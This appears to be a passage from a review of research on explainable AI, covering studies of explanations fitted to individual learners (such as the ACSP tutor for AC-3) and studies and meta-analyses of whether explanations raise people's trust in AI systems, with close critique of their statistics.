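Ai and colleagues suggest two ways to make a difficult explanation easier to understand. One is to fit it to the learner's mistakes. Metagol inferred from one participant's wrong move that he was trying to stop the opponent from completing an island. An explanation could have shown him that he would have won at once by completing an island himself. The machine would then also learn from the person, which would partly answer the objection that Michie's levels cover communication in only one direction.

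The other suggestion is to break a complex idea into parts and teach the simpler ones first. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, tested this with merge sort, a method for putting a list in order. Its main step is merging two lists that are already in order. The sorter compares the first item of each, moves the smaller one to a new list and repeats until one list is empty, then adds the rest of the other. Merging single items into pairs, pairs into fours and so on can sort a list of any length.

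Participants sorted pictures of fruit by weight, using a balance scale that compared two fruits at a time. Some learned to merge before learning to sort, and others learned to sort first. Within each order, about half received explanations of merging based on rules that a version of Metagol had learned. Nobody received an explanation of sorting. Ai and colleagues recruited 124 people through Mechanical Turk and analysed data from 79 of them, with 19 or 20 in each of the four groups.

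Ai and colleagues expected learning to merge before learning to sort to help because it shrinks the search for a sorting method. The learned sorting program needs five clauses that draw on six concepts. If merging is already available as a concept, the program needs only three clauses, although they draw on eight concepts. By their measure, this reduces the search from 6^5 = 7,776 possibilities to 8^3 = 512.

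People who learned merging first sorted better (p = 0.001). However, everyone took the sorting test at the end, so those who had learned merging first took it right after their sorting practice, while the others had learned merging in between. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that people remember recent material better, and this could account for some or all of the difference.

The explanations had no significant effect on how well people merged or sorted. Ai and colleagues had predicted that the explanations would not improve merging, because the learned rules contained no shortcut and so took no less effort to follow than merging unaided. The result fits the cognitive window, as did the result for immediate wins, but the explanations could also have failed for other reasons.

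The explanations may still have changed how people sorted. Ai and colleagues recorded which fruits each person compared and in what order, then matched these records against 24 sorting programs. Among people who learned merging first with explanations, the number who used something like quick sort rose from 7 of 20 in training to 13 in the test. Quick sort divides a list into items lighter and heavier than a chosen one, then sorts each part separately. Answers that resembled quick sort scored higher than the group's other answers. Among people who learned merging first without explanations, the number who used something like merge sort rose from 2 of 20 to 9, but this did not improve their scores.

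Ai and colleagues believe that the explanations taught people to avoid unnecessary comparisons, which helped them find an efficient way to sort. Oddly, though, people who received explanations of merging took up quick sort, while those who received none took up merge sort. Ai and colleagues also examined several methods in each group and reported the most distinctive change, which makes it more likely that some of the changes arose by chance.

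Unlike most of the experiments described so far, this one measured an ability. Before the training, participants took an abstract reasoning test in which they chose the missing piece of a pattern. Ai and colleagues kept those who scored within one standard deviation of the average and excluded the other 45. They could have used the excluded participants' scores to find out whether people who reason well gain more from an explanation than those who reason less well.

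## A tutoring system whose explanations helped some students and not others

In *Toward Personalized XAI* (2021), Conati, Barral and colleagues examined whether explanations help some people more than others. They tested students on eleven abilities and personality traits, then had them use tutoring software that could explain its own hints.

### What the tutor teaches and how it picks a hint

The Adaptive CSP applet (ACSP), from the University of British Columbia, teaches AC-3, an algorithm for constraint satisfaction problems. In these problems, every variable needs a value, and the values must satisfy all the constraints. Suppose meetings A and B can each start at one, two or three o'clock, and A has to come before B. A can't start at three, because B would have no later slot, and B can't start at one. AC-3 deletes impossible values like these, one constraint at a time. If several values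 remain, as they do here, the student splits the problem into cases, such as A at one o'clock and A at two, and solves each separately.

The applet draws the problem as a network. Students can click a link to check one constraint, go through the algorithm in small steps, let the program check everything automatically, return to an earlier case, or reset the problem.

The hints are about how to use these tools. They are based on records of 110 earlier students who worked without hints and took a test before and after. A program sorted these students into a group that learned more and a group that learned less, then extracted four rules describing the behaviour of the first group and fifteen describing the second. For instance, students who learned more tended to pause after clicking on a link, while those who learned less often reset the problem. Each rule has a weight, which is higher if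 the behaviour is common in its group and rare in the other.

After every action, the tutor scores the student against each group of learners by adding up the weights of the group's rules that her behaviour matches and dividing by the total weight of that group's rules. In one of Conati and colleagues' examples, a student matches none of the rules for better learners, so she scores 0 out of 376. She matches rules worth 432 of the 1,383 points for weaker learners, a score of 0.31, so the tutor predicts that she will learn less. It then ranks the possible hints by the weights of the rules behind them. The hint to reset less has a weight of 98, compared with 87 for using the automatic check less and 18 for pausing longer after small steps, so the student receives the hint to reset less. If she hasn't changed her behaviour after 40 more actions, the tutor can repeat the hint and highlight the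 relevant part of the screen.

In an earlier trial with two groups of 19, students learned AC-3 better with these hints than without them.

### Six pages of reasons

A button below each hint opens the explanation, which consists of six pages.

| Page | Content |
|---|---|
| Why am I delivered this hint? | How the tutor's prediction about the student led to the hint |
| Why am I predicted to be lower learning? | The student's own actions and the rules they match |
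| Why are the rules used for classification? | The earlier students whose records produced the rules |
| How was my score computed? | The two divisions, with the student's own figures |
| How was my hint chosen? | The ranked list of possible hints |
| How was my hint's rank calculated? | The calculation behind the ranks |

The three "why" pages are on tabs. The "how" pages lie deeper, and students reach them through the second tab.

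Unlike the sentences generated for Frogger, these pages give the program's actual reasons, because the software fills them in from the calculations that produced the hint. Conati and colleagues left out how the program had sorted the earlier students and extracted the rules, because they thought the algorithms were too complicated to explain. Each page had a button to ask for more, but only one student used it.

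An accurate explanation of a hint also doesn't prove that the hint's advice is good. Students who often reset learned less, but perhaps they reset because they were already lost. In that case, the page would correctly report the tutor's reason for the hint, but resetting less might still not help.

### The first study

Conati and colleagues recruited 72 students at their university who knew enough computer science to follow the material. The students took the trait tests, read a textbook chapter on AC-3, took a test on it, solved three problems with the applet, and then took a similar test. An eye tracker recorded where they looked.

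The tutor classified 25 of them as learning well and gave them no hints, which left 47 for the analysis. Thirty had access to explanations and 17 did not. The researchers showed the 30 how to open the explanations but did not require them to, and 24 did so at least once. The other six mostly wrote that the hint was clear enough or that they hadn't wanted a hint.

On average, the 24 students who opened explanations did so for three quarters of their hints and looked at them for 38.5 seconds per hint. The time ranged from less than a second to 140 seconds. Most visits were to the first two "why" pages, and nobody opened the page on how the tutor calculates ranks.

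Students with a higher need for cognition, the inclination to engage in demanding thinking, looked at the explanations for longer (p = 0.008). This trait accounted for about 28% of the variation in attention among the 24 students. Conati and colleagues corrected for testing two measures of use but not for testing eleven traits, and the result would narrowly miss significance under a simple correction for the traits. It is still fairly believable, because people who enjoy mental effort could be expected to spend longer reading six pages about a classification algorithm.

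The researchers measured learning as the share of the possible improvement that a student achieved. For example, a student who goes from 10 to 15 marks out of 20 has gained 5 of a possible 10, or 0.5. The average gain was 0.49 for students who opened explanations and 0.45 for those who had none, so explanations made no clear difference overall. But students low in conscientiousness, who are less organised and diligent about their goals, tended to learn more with explanations than without, while students high in it tended to learn less (p = 0.035).

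Conati and colleagues suggest that conscientious students follow hints even without an explanation, while others need a reason to. They call this a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is weak. Even if none of the eleven traits made a difference, there would be a 43% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05, assuming the tests were independent.

**Reading proficiency and confusion.** Good readers found the hints less confusing with explanations, while weaker readers found them more confusing (p = 0.0016). This is the only one of the three trait results that concerns an ability. It is plausible because the pages contain a lot of text, and it suggests that an accurate explanation can add to the confusion of someone who struggles to read it. However, students rated their own confusion, and the reading test mainly measures English vocabulary. Conati and colleagues also tested for effects of eleven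 traits on nine ratings, 99 tests in all, but corrected only for the nine ratings. Two other abilities they tested, perceptual speed and visual working memory, had no significant effect on attention, learning or any rating.

The 24 students who opened the explanations gave higher ratings than the 17 who had none for trusting the tutor's hints, finding them helpful and wanting them again. Their ratings for understanding why they had received the hints were not significantly higher, although that was what the explanations described.

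The comparison is also unfair because students could choose whether to open the explanations. One of the six who opened none wrote that the hint hadn't been useful, so the explanation probably wouldn't be either. The researchers excluded these six, but they couldn't identify the similar students who must have been in the group without explanations. If the proportion was the same, that group had about three such students among its 17. Some of the difference in trust may therefore come from comparing students who were interested in the hints with a group that included some who weren't.

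### Showing the first page without waiting for a click

The first study suggested that some students would learn more from explanations but tend not to read them. In *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024) tried to get such students to read more. They recruited 39 students who scored below the first study's medians for both need for cognition and conscientiousness.

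Sixteen students used the original tutor, which showed explanations only when they clicked a button. The other 23 used a version that automatically opened the first explanation page beside each hint. If they tried to close the explanation within 27 seconds, they saw a box that described its value and asked whether they were sure. Three of the 23 received no hints, so the analysis covers 36 students.

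| | Explanations behind a button | First page shown with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent looking at explanations, per hint | 6.6 seconds | 34.1 seconds |
| Students who went beyond the first page | 3 of 16 | 14 of 20 |
| Average learning gain | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The attention figures leave out three students whose eye-tracking data were lost and three outliers, and the learning figures leave out one outlier from each group.

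The box contributed little. Of the ten students who saw it, seven dismissed it and three stayed for another 10 to 28 seconds. Opening the first page automatically seems to have mattered more. Students who had not asked for the page looked at it for about as long per hint as those who had (12 and 13 seconds). But students spent less time on the page as it reappeared, going from between about 5 and 40 seconds the first few times to less than 5 seconds by the fourth.

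Students who saw the page automatically also gave higher ratings for understanding why they received hints in general. They rated the explanations as more distracting and more confusing than the other group did. These differences were large but not statistically significant, and only seven students in the other group had opened an explanation and could rate it. Some students complained that the text was too long, and others that the window appeared too often. The window also covered part of the problem they were trying to solve.

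### A very large gain in learning

The difference in learning has an effect size of d = 2.88, which means the two groups' average gains are 2.88 standard deviations apart. By convention, 0.8 counts as large. If the gains in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen student from the group with the automatic page would have learned more than one from the other group about 98% of the time. This is a remarkable difference for half a minute of reading per hint, and it needs replication before anyone relies on its size.

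The gap is partly due to how little the comparison group learned. In the first study, students who had the same hints but no explanations gained 0.45 on average, more than twice as much as this comparison group, which could also open explanations. Low conscientiousness may partly explain the smaller gain.

It is also unclear how the explanations would have produced the gain. Bahel and colleagues found that students who looked at explanations for longer learned more (a correlation of 0.5), but they combined both groups in this calculation. The group with the automatic page was higher on both measures, which would produce a correlation even if reading time made no difference within either group. The two comparison students who spent by far the longest on the later pages learned very little. The reasons on the page may have persuaded students to follow the hints, or a window that was hard to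 ignore may have made them stop and read the hint itself. Testing a page of the same size without the reasons would help separate these possibilities.

### Fitted to the student, or better for everyone?

Bahel and colleagues describe their version as personalised, but both groups got the same six pages and only the delivery differed. They tried it only on students with low scores, so we can't tell whether it suits these students in particular or would be better for everyone.

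Some of the comparison students' comments support the second possibility. Nine of the 16 never opened an explanation, and three of those nine hadn't noticed the button. Failing to make the button noticeable is a fault in the screen design, and high-scoring students could miss it too.

To find out, researchers would have to show the first page automatically to highly conscientious students as well. If these students also learned more, the tutor could do this for everyone without a personality test. If they learned less, as the first study weakly suggests, designers would have a reason to make the tutor treat the two groups differently.

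A 2019 experiment with a music recommender provides some evidence on this point. In *To Explain or not to Explain*, by Millecamp, Htun and colleagues, 71 people each made one playlist with explanations and one without. They set sliders for qualities such as energy and danceability, and a "Why?" button opened a bar chart comparing a recommended song with these settings. People low in need for cognition were more confident in the playlist they made with explanations. The quarter of users with the highest need for cognition were more confident in the one they made without, and some of them commented that the reasons were obvious anyway.

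Conati and colleagues report that the effect of need for cognition disappeared in a follow-up by the same team where the explanations were always visible. One interpretation is that the trait matters mainly when people have to decide whether to open an explanation. If so, showing explanations to everyone may remove the need to personalise them. But the team measured people's confidence in their playlists, which may not reflect the playlists' quality.

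### What people claim to know

A designer could also fit explanations to what people know, but Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues (2019) found in *I Can Do Better Than Your AI* that people's own reports are a poor measure of their knowledge. Their 529 online participants played a game in which three diners split the bill and each orders a hotdog or a lobster. Everyone scores 20 points if all three order hotdogs and about 13 if all three order lobster, but in any single round a player scores more with lobster. The other two diners were programs that mostly copied the player's last order, so ordering lobster could lower the player's score in later rounds. An automated adviser recommended a dish, and some players also saw a bar chart of the points it predicted for each dish.

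Before the game, players rated how familiar they were with similar games. The chart affected how often players followed the advice only among the quarter who reported the least familiarity, who followed it in about 40% of rounds with the chart and 30% without it. Among the quarter who reported the most familiarity, the chart had no significant effect on how often they followed the advice, but they became worse at estimating how the other diners were responding to them.

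Bahel and colleagues summarise this as a benefit for players with low proficiency, but Schaffer and colleagues measured proficiency separately, with a test on the rules and strategy. Players who said they were more familiar with the game tended to score lower on that test (a correlation of about −0.3). A system that gave simple explanations only to people who call themselves beginners would therefore miss many who need them.

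### Recent trials of explanations adapted to the individual

Language models make it easy to rewrite an explanation for each recipient, but the versions may not be very distinctive. *Mind the Prompt* (2026) describes explanations of task plans that a language model adapted to profiles such as AI expert and non-expert. Evaluators matched an explanation to its intended profile in 49.8% of responses in a construction example and 62.4% in an agricultural one. These figures measure how visible the adaptations were, not whether they helped, since a non-expert might benefit from a simpler text without recognising that it was meant for non-experts.

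*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025) included the comparison that the ACSP follow-up lacked. Participants directed a simulated self-driving car through a city. At each junction, an assistant suggested a turn and explained it with a sentence, a highlighted image or a decision tree. About 30% of the suggestions were wrong. These came with faulty explanations, which participants had learned to recognise by signs such as a mention of the weather.

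In a first study with 30 people, sentences were the most popular explanations, and participants accepted less bad advice with them than with highlighted images. However, people did not do best with the kind of explanation they personally preferred. Silva and colleagues therefore built a program that weighs the two against each other:

chance of showing a kind of explanation = λ × (chance based on preference) + (1 − λ) × (chance based on performance)

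The weight on preferences, λ, is higher when the program predicts that the person will take the right turn without help. Suppose someone likes decision trees but makes mistakes with them, so that selecting by her preferences alone would give her a tree 60% of the time, and selecting by her performance alone would give her one 20% of the time. Her chance of getting a tree is then 56% at an easy junction, where λ = 0.9, and 32% at a hard one, where λ = 0.3.

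In a second study with 60 people, participants accepted less bad advice with this program than with randomly chosen explanations or with explanations chosen only by preference. But the program did not differ significantly from giving everyone explanations in sentences. Silva and colleagues conclude that it is no worse than the best single kind of explanation, and could save designers from finding out which kind is best. The study is weak evidence that the program is no worse, because it could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction. Each person compared the program with only one of four alternatives, so if the groups were equal, about 15 people compared it with sentences alone.

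The strongest result in favour of fitting explanations to their readers comes from *Learning from How Users Interpret* (Munduku, 2026), an experiment that varied only the order of six sentences. The 122 participants first wrote down how they understood four offers, such as a mobile phone plan. Software then identified the kinds of information each person wrote about most. Someone who wrote mostly about cost later saw the sentence about price first, and if she tended to mention price and travel together, those two sentences appeared next to each other.

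Participants then read explanations of four recommendations, such as a concert or a cooking workshop, and answered two questions about each from memory. They got 86.5% right when the order of the sentences followed their own profile, 66.0% when it followed another participant's, and 63.9% when it followed the average of all the others. They got 73.0% right when a language model chose the order using their profile and the content of the sentences.

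Here everyone received the same content, and the fitted order worked better than both a badly fitted order and a single order for everyone, which is the comparison needed to show that fitting matters. The fitted order cut errors by more than half, which is surprising because participants had only six sentences of about a dozen words each to read and could take as long as they liked. The sentences described details of the event, such as price, travel and availability, and not how a system had come to recommend it. Munduku therefore shows that a fitted order can help people take in and remember facts about a recommendation, but whether it would also help a student follow the ACSP's reasons for a hint remains to be tested.

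## Whether explanations raise the trust people report

Designers often add explanations hoping that people will trust a system more. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, examined whether this happens with a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one estimate. They searched three databases for computer science papers from 2017 to 2024 with both "explainability" and "trust" in the title, abstract or keywords. The search returned 1,305 records, and they kept 90, leaving out those that did not report the statistics they needed.

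### An average correlation of about 0.2

Their result is a correlation between how explainable a system is and how much people trust it. Correlations range from −1 to 1, and a correlation of 0 means that the two quantities have no linear relationship.

Atf and Lewis calculated the average correlation in two ways. A fixed-effect model, which assumes that all 90 studies estimate the same true correlation and differ only by chance, gave 0.204. A random-effects model, which allows the true correlation to differ from study to study, gave 0.196, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. The random-effects model is more realistic when the studies cover different systems, tasks and people.

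A correlation of 0.196 is weak. If explainability and trust both follow a bell curve and we split people at the middle on each, about 56% of the people with the more explainable systems would be in the more trusting half, compared with 44% of the others. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in trust that goes together with explainability, about 4% (0.196² = 0.038).

The confidence interval is narrow, but it describes only the average correlation. Tau-squared and I-squared describe how much the studies disagree. Tau-squared, the variance of the true correlations across studies, is 0.009. I-squared, the share of the variation in the results that chance does not account for, is 78%. I-squared follows from tau-squared and the typical study size. The published intervals imply an average of about 390 people per study, and in a study of that size chance alone produces a variance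 of about 1/390, or 0.0026. I-squared is therefore 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0026), or 78%.

A designer who wants to know what to expect from a new system needs a likely range for the true correlation in a single study. The square root of tau-squared (0.009) is 0.095, so about 95% of true correlations should lie within 1.96 × 0.095 = 0.19 of the average, or between about 0.01 and 0.38. This assumes that tau-squared is on the same scale as the correlation, which Atf and Lewis do not specify. In the next study, the correlation between explainability and trust might be close to zero or about twice the average.

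### Problems with the average

Atf and Lewis call the correlation moderate in their abstract and weak in their results. It is weak by the scale they cite, which classes 0.1 to 0.3 as weak. They also report two different Z-values (the estimate divided by its standard error) for the random-effects result, 17.1 and 7.68. The first fits the interval they give, while the second implies a wider one, from about 0.15 to 0.24. The average correlation is above zero in either case.

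The selection of studies is a more serious problem. Sixty of the 90 studies measured trust with questionnaires, and the other 30 used qualitative methods such as interviews and observation. Atf and Lewis excluded qualitative studies that reported no statistics, so these 30 may have reported some, but Atf and Lewis do not explain how they obtained correlations from qualitative data. The search could also have missed studies that found no effect on trust, because researchers who measured several outcomes and saw no change in trust may well have left the word out of the abstract.

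Atf and Lewis's correlation of 0.196 does not establish their conclusion that explainability "does indeed bolster trust". Some studies in this field randomly assign people to see an explanation or not, while others ask the users of one system how explainable they find it and how much they trust it. In the second kind of study, someone who likes the system will tend to rate it highly on both questions, and someone who already trusts it may be more willing to accept its explanations as clear. Atf and Lewis do not separate the two kinds, so we can't tell how much of the correlation comes from explanations raising trust. A similar doubt applies to the tutoring system for AC-3, because the students who trusted its hints more had chosen to open the explanations.

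Trust can also come from sources other than explanations. Atf and Lewis describe a project by Cech and Wagner in Vienna, in which residents used a tool that calculated the carbon footprint of their travel. The residents appreciated the detailed account of the calculation, but it had little effect on their trust. They trusted the tool largely because they believed it was made by researchers rather than a company seeking profit.

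### A symptom checker and two diseases

*The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence—Driven Symptom Checker* (Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2021) tested whether an explanation changes trust by randomly assigning one of four explanations to each of 750 people in the UK. Each person watched a three-minute video of a chatbot that asked about someone's symptoms and then suggested a disease. For about half of them, the disease was migraine, which affects one person in seven. For the others, it was temporal arteritis, an inflammation of arteries in the head that is rare even among people over 50.

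| Explanation | Migraine | Temporal arteritis |
|---|---|---|
| Most influential symptoms | A headache that came on slowly, and nausea | Severe pain at the temples, and a painful scalp and jaw |
| Earlier cases | 8,217 people with these symptoms had migraine | 8,217 people with these symptoms had temporal arteritis |
| Counterfactual | Without the nausea, a tension headache | Without the scalp and jaw pain, a migraine |
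| None | – | – |

Participants then answered questions about their faith in the explanation, willingness to rely on it, satisfaction and comprehension. Woodcock and colleagues expected the counterfactual to do best because it answers the kind of contrastive question that Miller found people ask.

Reported trust did not differ significantly among the four groups, including the one that received no explanation, for either migraine (p = 0.65) or temporal arteritis (p = 0.09). One reason may be that the conversation itself was informative. Anyone who watched the chatbot ask about jaw pain could guess that jaw pain mattered, and every video also included a description of the disease.

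Woodcock and colleagues treat the result for temporal arteritis as marginal and argue that explanations matter more when people know less about the disease. The data don't establish this, because the researchers analysed each disease separately and didn't directly compare the effect of explanations between the two. They also had only about 94 people for each combination of disease and explanation. A comparison between two groups of that size would miss a small difference, of 0.2 standard deviations, about seven times in ten.

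The disease affected people's answers more clearly than the explanation did. Answers for the two diseases differed significantly among people who saw the influential symptoms (p = 0.001), the earlier cases (p = 0.049) or no explanation (p = 0.006), and the difference fell just short of significance among those who saw the counterfactual (p = 0.053). People who received no explanation found the migraine diagnosis easier to comprehend, but those who saw the influential symptoms tended to have more faith in the diagnosis of temporal arteritis, perhaps because a painful scalp and jaw are distinctive, while many illnesses cause headache and nausea.

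Familiarity is only one possible reason for these differences. Woodcock and colleagues inferred it from how common each disease is, without asking participants what they knew. The diseases also differ in how alarming they are. Of those who saw the migraine video, 70% thought the disease not very serious, compared with 10% of those who saw the other video, which ended with the booking of an urgent appointment. Fear may change how people judge an explanation, whatever they know about the disease.

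Participants' written comments suggest that the explanations did not address the illnesses some of them had in mind. Of the 195 people who left a comment, 59 worried that the chatbot might have overlooked something more serious. The counterfactual for temporal arteritis shows why the diagnosis was not migraine, but someone who has heard that strokes can cause a headache may want to know why it was not a stroke. In Miller's terms, the explanation used the wrong foil for that person. Woodcock and colleagues recommend that symptom checkers find out which diseases a person has in mind and explain why those are unlikely. They did not test this, and all their participants were watching someone else's consultation, with no symptoms of their own to worry about.

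### Explanations for cooking an egg

Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, compared explanations that differed only in form. They used Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings for a machine when nobody knows the formula connecting settings to results. The program tries some settings, uses the results to estimate which others look promising, and tries those next. Engineers using such a program often can't tell which of its recommended settings they should still adjust.

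The experiment used a simulated egg cooker with six settings, including the egg's mass, its starting temperature and the altitude. The recommended settings were slightly wrong. The 213 online participants had up to five attempts to correct them and produce a perfect soft-boiled egg, and after each attempt they learned whether the egg was undercooked or overcooked. They cooked three eggs without an explanation and then three with one. The explanation was a bar chart, a list of rules or a sentence written by GPT-4, and it showed which settings to leave alone and how to adjust the rest.

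Participants filled in a standard questionnaire on trust in automation after each set of three eggs. The table shows their average total scores.

| Format | Without explanation | With explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 56.4 | 59.9 | +3.5 |
| Bar chart | 60.2 | 62.8 | +2.6 |
| Sentence | 59.3 | 60.9 | +1.6 |
| All three | 58.6 | 61.2 | +2.6 |

The overall rise is statistically significant, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. Participants also produced more perfect eggs with explanations (54%) than without (29%).

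The experiment cannot show that the explanations caused either improvement, because everyone cooked without them first. Chakraborty and colleagues gave each participant six different eggs in random order so that nobody could reuse an earlier answer, but this did not stop people from getting better at moving the sliders and judging how far to move them. Familiarity with such systems was one of the parts of the trust questionnaire on which scores rose, and cooking three more eggs could raise it even without explanations. If half the participants had started with the explanations, the researchers could have separated the effect of explanations from that of practice.

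The explanations also included new advice along with reasons. For an ostrich egg, the program recommended a yolk-to-white ratio of 0.8, an egg temperature of 32 degrees and a yolk temperature of 63. The explanation advised a ratio between 0.6 and 0.7, an egg temperature between 32 and 34 and a yolk temperature between 61 and 62. The correct values were 0.7, 34 and 62, each at the top of the advised range. This advice is closer to a better recommendation than to an account of why the program made the first one. People may have trusted the program more simply because it had helped them cook more eggs properly.

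The comparison between formats is sounder because Chakraborty and colleagues assigned formats at random. They found no significant difference in trust (p = 0.26) or in the number of perfect eggs (p = 0.47), and they conclude that format does not matter. But with 71 people per format, the experiment rules out a large difference, not a modest one. Trust rose about twice as much with rules as with sentences, which could be a real effect or chance.

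Whether participants felt they understood more after the explanations depended on how the question was worded. On two questions the researchers wrote themselves, agreement rose by more than half a point on a five-point scale, but the average on the standard questionnaire's items about understanding and predictability was 3.3 both before and after.

### Adding text to charts

The study by Truss and colleagues avoids the main weakness of the egg experiment. Its 128 participants also saw every system with and without an explanation in words, but half saw the charts alone first and half saw the charts with text first. The researchers registered the plan in advance. After each of seven scenarios, such as credit risk, heart attacks and faulty circuit boards, participants rated how far they agreed that they understood how the model worked and that they trusted its prediction.

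The text, which GPT-5.6 Sol wrote, raised average trust from 3.76 to 4.01 on a five-point scale. Trust rose in all seven scenarios, significantly in six. Only 75 people passed all the attention checks, but the rise was about the same among them. It was also similar in an earlier sample of 63 people who read text by an older model. This is good evidence that adding such text makes people say they trust a prediction more.

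The rise is about 0.27 standard deviations. In an experiment with two equal groups, Atf and Lewis's average correlation of 0.196 would correspond to about 0.4. We would expect a smaller effect in an experiment if surveys that ask the same people about both explainability and trust had inflated that average, but one experiment can't show that they did.

Trust also rose more among people with at least a master's degree (0.42 points) than among the rest (0.16 points). It rose more among people who often use AI, but less among those who often use tools that explain AI. Truss and colleagues had not planned the comparison by education and advise caution about it.

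They also asked whether the text raised trust by way of understanding. A mediation analysis divides the total effect into a part that passes through a third variable and a part that does not:

rise in trust = rise in understanding × link between understanding and trust + remainder

0.255 = 0.351 × 0.682 + 0.016

If one person's rating of her understanding rose by a point more than another's, her rating of trust tended to rise by 0.682 points more. The product, 0.239 (95% confidence interval 0.115 to 0.380), accounts for 94% of the rise in trust. The remainder is not significantly different from zero.

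The researchers controlled only whether the text appeared, not how well anyone understood it, so their calculation cannot show which rating influenced the other. The text may have helped people understand the models and therefore trust them. But someone who trusts a system more after reading a fluent paragraph may also decide that she must have understood it. If we swap the two ratings, a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that nearly two thirds of the rise in understanding would appear to come from increased trust.

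Both figures are also opinions that the same person gave seconds apart, on the same page and scale. Anything that made the page more pleasant would raise both and create a link between them. Truss and colleagues accept that the text may have created only an illusion of understanding, and recommend adding comprehension checks.

People spent so little time on the page that their sense of understanding is more likely to have been an illusion. The text about the circuit board was nearly 200 words long. In the main study, half the participants spent less than 15 seconds on that page, including the time they took to give their ratings. To finish the text, they would have had to read almost 800 words a minute. Yet self-rated understanding rose most in this scenario, by 0.53 points. In the earlier sample, people spent about twice as long on the pages with text, and their trust rose only slightly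 more.

Truss and colleagues had also instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to mention any improvements in accuracy from the original studies, so the circuit-board text reported that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. A reader who noticed only those two numbers could reasonably trust the system more without understanding it any better. To separate the effect of the accuracy figures from that of the explanation, the researchers could have shown some participants the figures alone.

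### Clinicians

Unlike clinicians, the people in these three experiments had nothing at stake and mostly no expertise in the subject. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) screened 778 articles for their review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, and found only ten that measured how explanations affected practising clinicians' trust. Five studies reported that explanations increased trust, three found no effect, and two found that they could increase or decrease it, depending on the explanation. The reviewers rated the risk of bias as at least moderate in all ten.

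A count like this gives a study of two physicians the same weight as one of 295. The larger study, by Liu and colleagues in Taiwan, is among the five positive results. It found that physicians who considered an AI's results more explainable were more inclined to trust and use it, which is again a link between two opinions. In another of the five, Evans and colleagues asked pathologists whether explanations had increased their trust, and 70% agreed, but people are not necessarily good at judging what changed their minds. A third study did not clearly report how many clinicians took part or how it measured trust.

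The three studies without an effect are just as uneven. One had only two physicians, far too few to detect an effect, and another had 13 radiologists and used their confidence as a stand-in for trust. In the third and much larger study, by Gaube and colleagues, 223 physicians examined X-rays with or without marks showing where the problem was. The marks had little or no effect on trust or on the physicians' confidence in their own diagnoses. They helped physicians without specialist training in radiology diagnose more accurately (p = 0.042), but did not significantly help radiologists (p = 0.12). An explanation can therefore be useful to people without increasing their trust.

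The two mixed results come from Naiseh and colleagues, who studied physicians and pharmacists working with cancer treatments. Some clinicians skipped the explanations because they found them too long, too complex or irrelevant, or because reading them delayed the decision. Others misunderstood them or used them only to confirm what they already thought. Naiseh and colleagues later studied 41 practitioners, who understood examples and counterfactuals more easily than other explanations but did not consider the system behind them any more competent. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that clear, concise and clinically relevant explanations tend to raise trust, while complex or contradictory ones can undermine it.

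A review of medical imaging, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reports more favourable results. Of 33 assessments, 24 reported that explanations increased clinicians' trust or confidence, seven had mixed results, one found no effect and one found a decrease. But the assessments used different measures, including trust scales, questionnaires about accepting technology and ratings of how plausible an explanation looked. Plausibility ratings are weak evidence of trust, because people can find an explanation plausible without trusting the system more.

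In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians diagnosed skin lesions with plain AI support and then, in the next phase, with explanations as well, the same order as in the egg experiment. Across 1,714 images, their trust in the AI's decisions was on average 17.5% higher with explanations.

The study's other averages seem inconsistent with a rise of that size. Over both phases, clinicians' trust ratings averaged 7.55 the 2,684 times they agreed with the AI and 4.8 the 744 times they disagreed, which gives an overall average of 6.95. The average with explanations was also about 6.95, so the average without them must have been nearly the same. The discrepancy may come from averaging percentage changes. If one clinician's rating rises from 2 to 4 (+100%) and another's falls from 4 to 2 (-50%), the average change is +25%, although their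 total trust is the same as before.

By contrast, clinicians trusted the AI much more when it agreed with them than when it disagreed. That is reasonable for an expert who has good grounds for her own diagnosis, but it limits how much an explanation can raise her trust.

### When trust ought to fall

All these studies examine whether explanations raise trust, and most of the researchers regard a rise as a good result. Rudin and colleagues, whom Atf and Lewis quote, disagree. They write that interpretable models could also lead people to distrust the models, and that such models "simply allow users to discern whether to trust them".

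Suppose the lender's credit analyst assumes that the formula counts a payment as missed only if it never came. An explanation then shows him that the formula also counts payments that arrived a day late. He trusts the scores less, and he is right to. The explanation worked, but a study that measured only his trust would record a failure.

Average trust ratings can hide whether explanations help people tell a good program from a bad one. Suppose that people without explanations rate their trust in both programs at 3.5 because they can't tell them apart. One kind of explanation raises both ratings to 4. Another raises the good program's rating to 4 and lowers the bad one's to 2.5, for an average of 3.25. The first kind raises average trust and the second lowers it, but only the second helps people tell the programs apart. Miller objects to trust scales because experimenters usually don't know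 whether participants should trust the system, and this objection also applies to averaging many such studies. Some of the variation that Atf and Lewis found may come from explanations that rightly lowered trust in poor systems, but they did not record how good the systems were.

None of the three experiments above could have detected such an effect. A physician had approved the symptom checker's diagnoses, and the egg cooker's explanations were accurate by design. Truss and colleagues took their seven scenarios from published work and did not compare good models with bad ones. Trust rose in all seven, perhaps because people learned something reassuring about each model, or perhaps because a well-written paragraph makes any model look better.

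The melanoma study included a small test of this kind, because its system also showed clinicians how certain it was of each diagnosis. They trusted the uncertain diagnoses about as much as the certain ones, with averages of 6.96 and 6.95. If the uncertain diagnoses were wrong more often, as we would expect, clinicians should have trusted them less.

A fall in trust is not always justified either. In the one imaging assessment that found a decrease, trust fell because the explanation marked the wrong parts of the image. The clinicians were right to trust the AI less if it had based its diagnosis on those parts, but if the method that drew the marks was inaccurate, the AI may have been working well. Only a test of whether the explanation was faithful could tell these cases apart.

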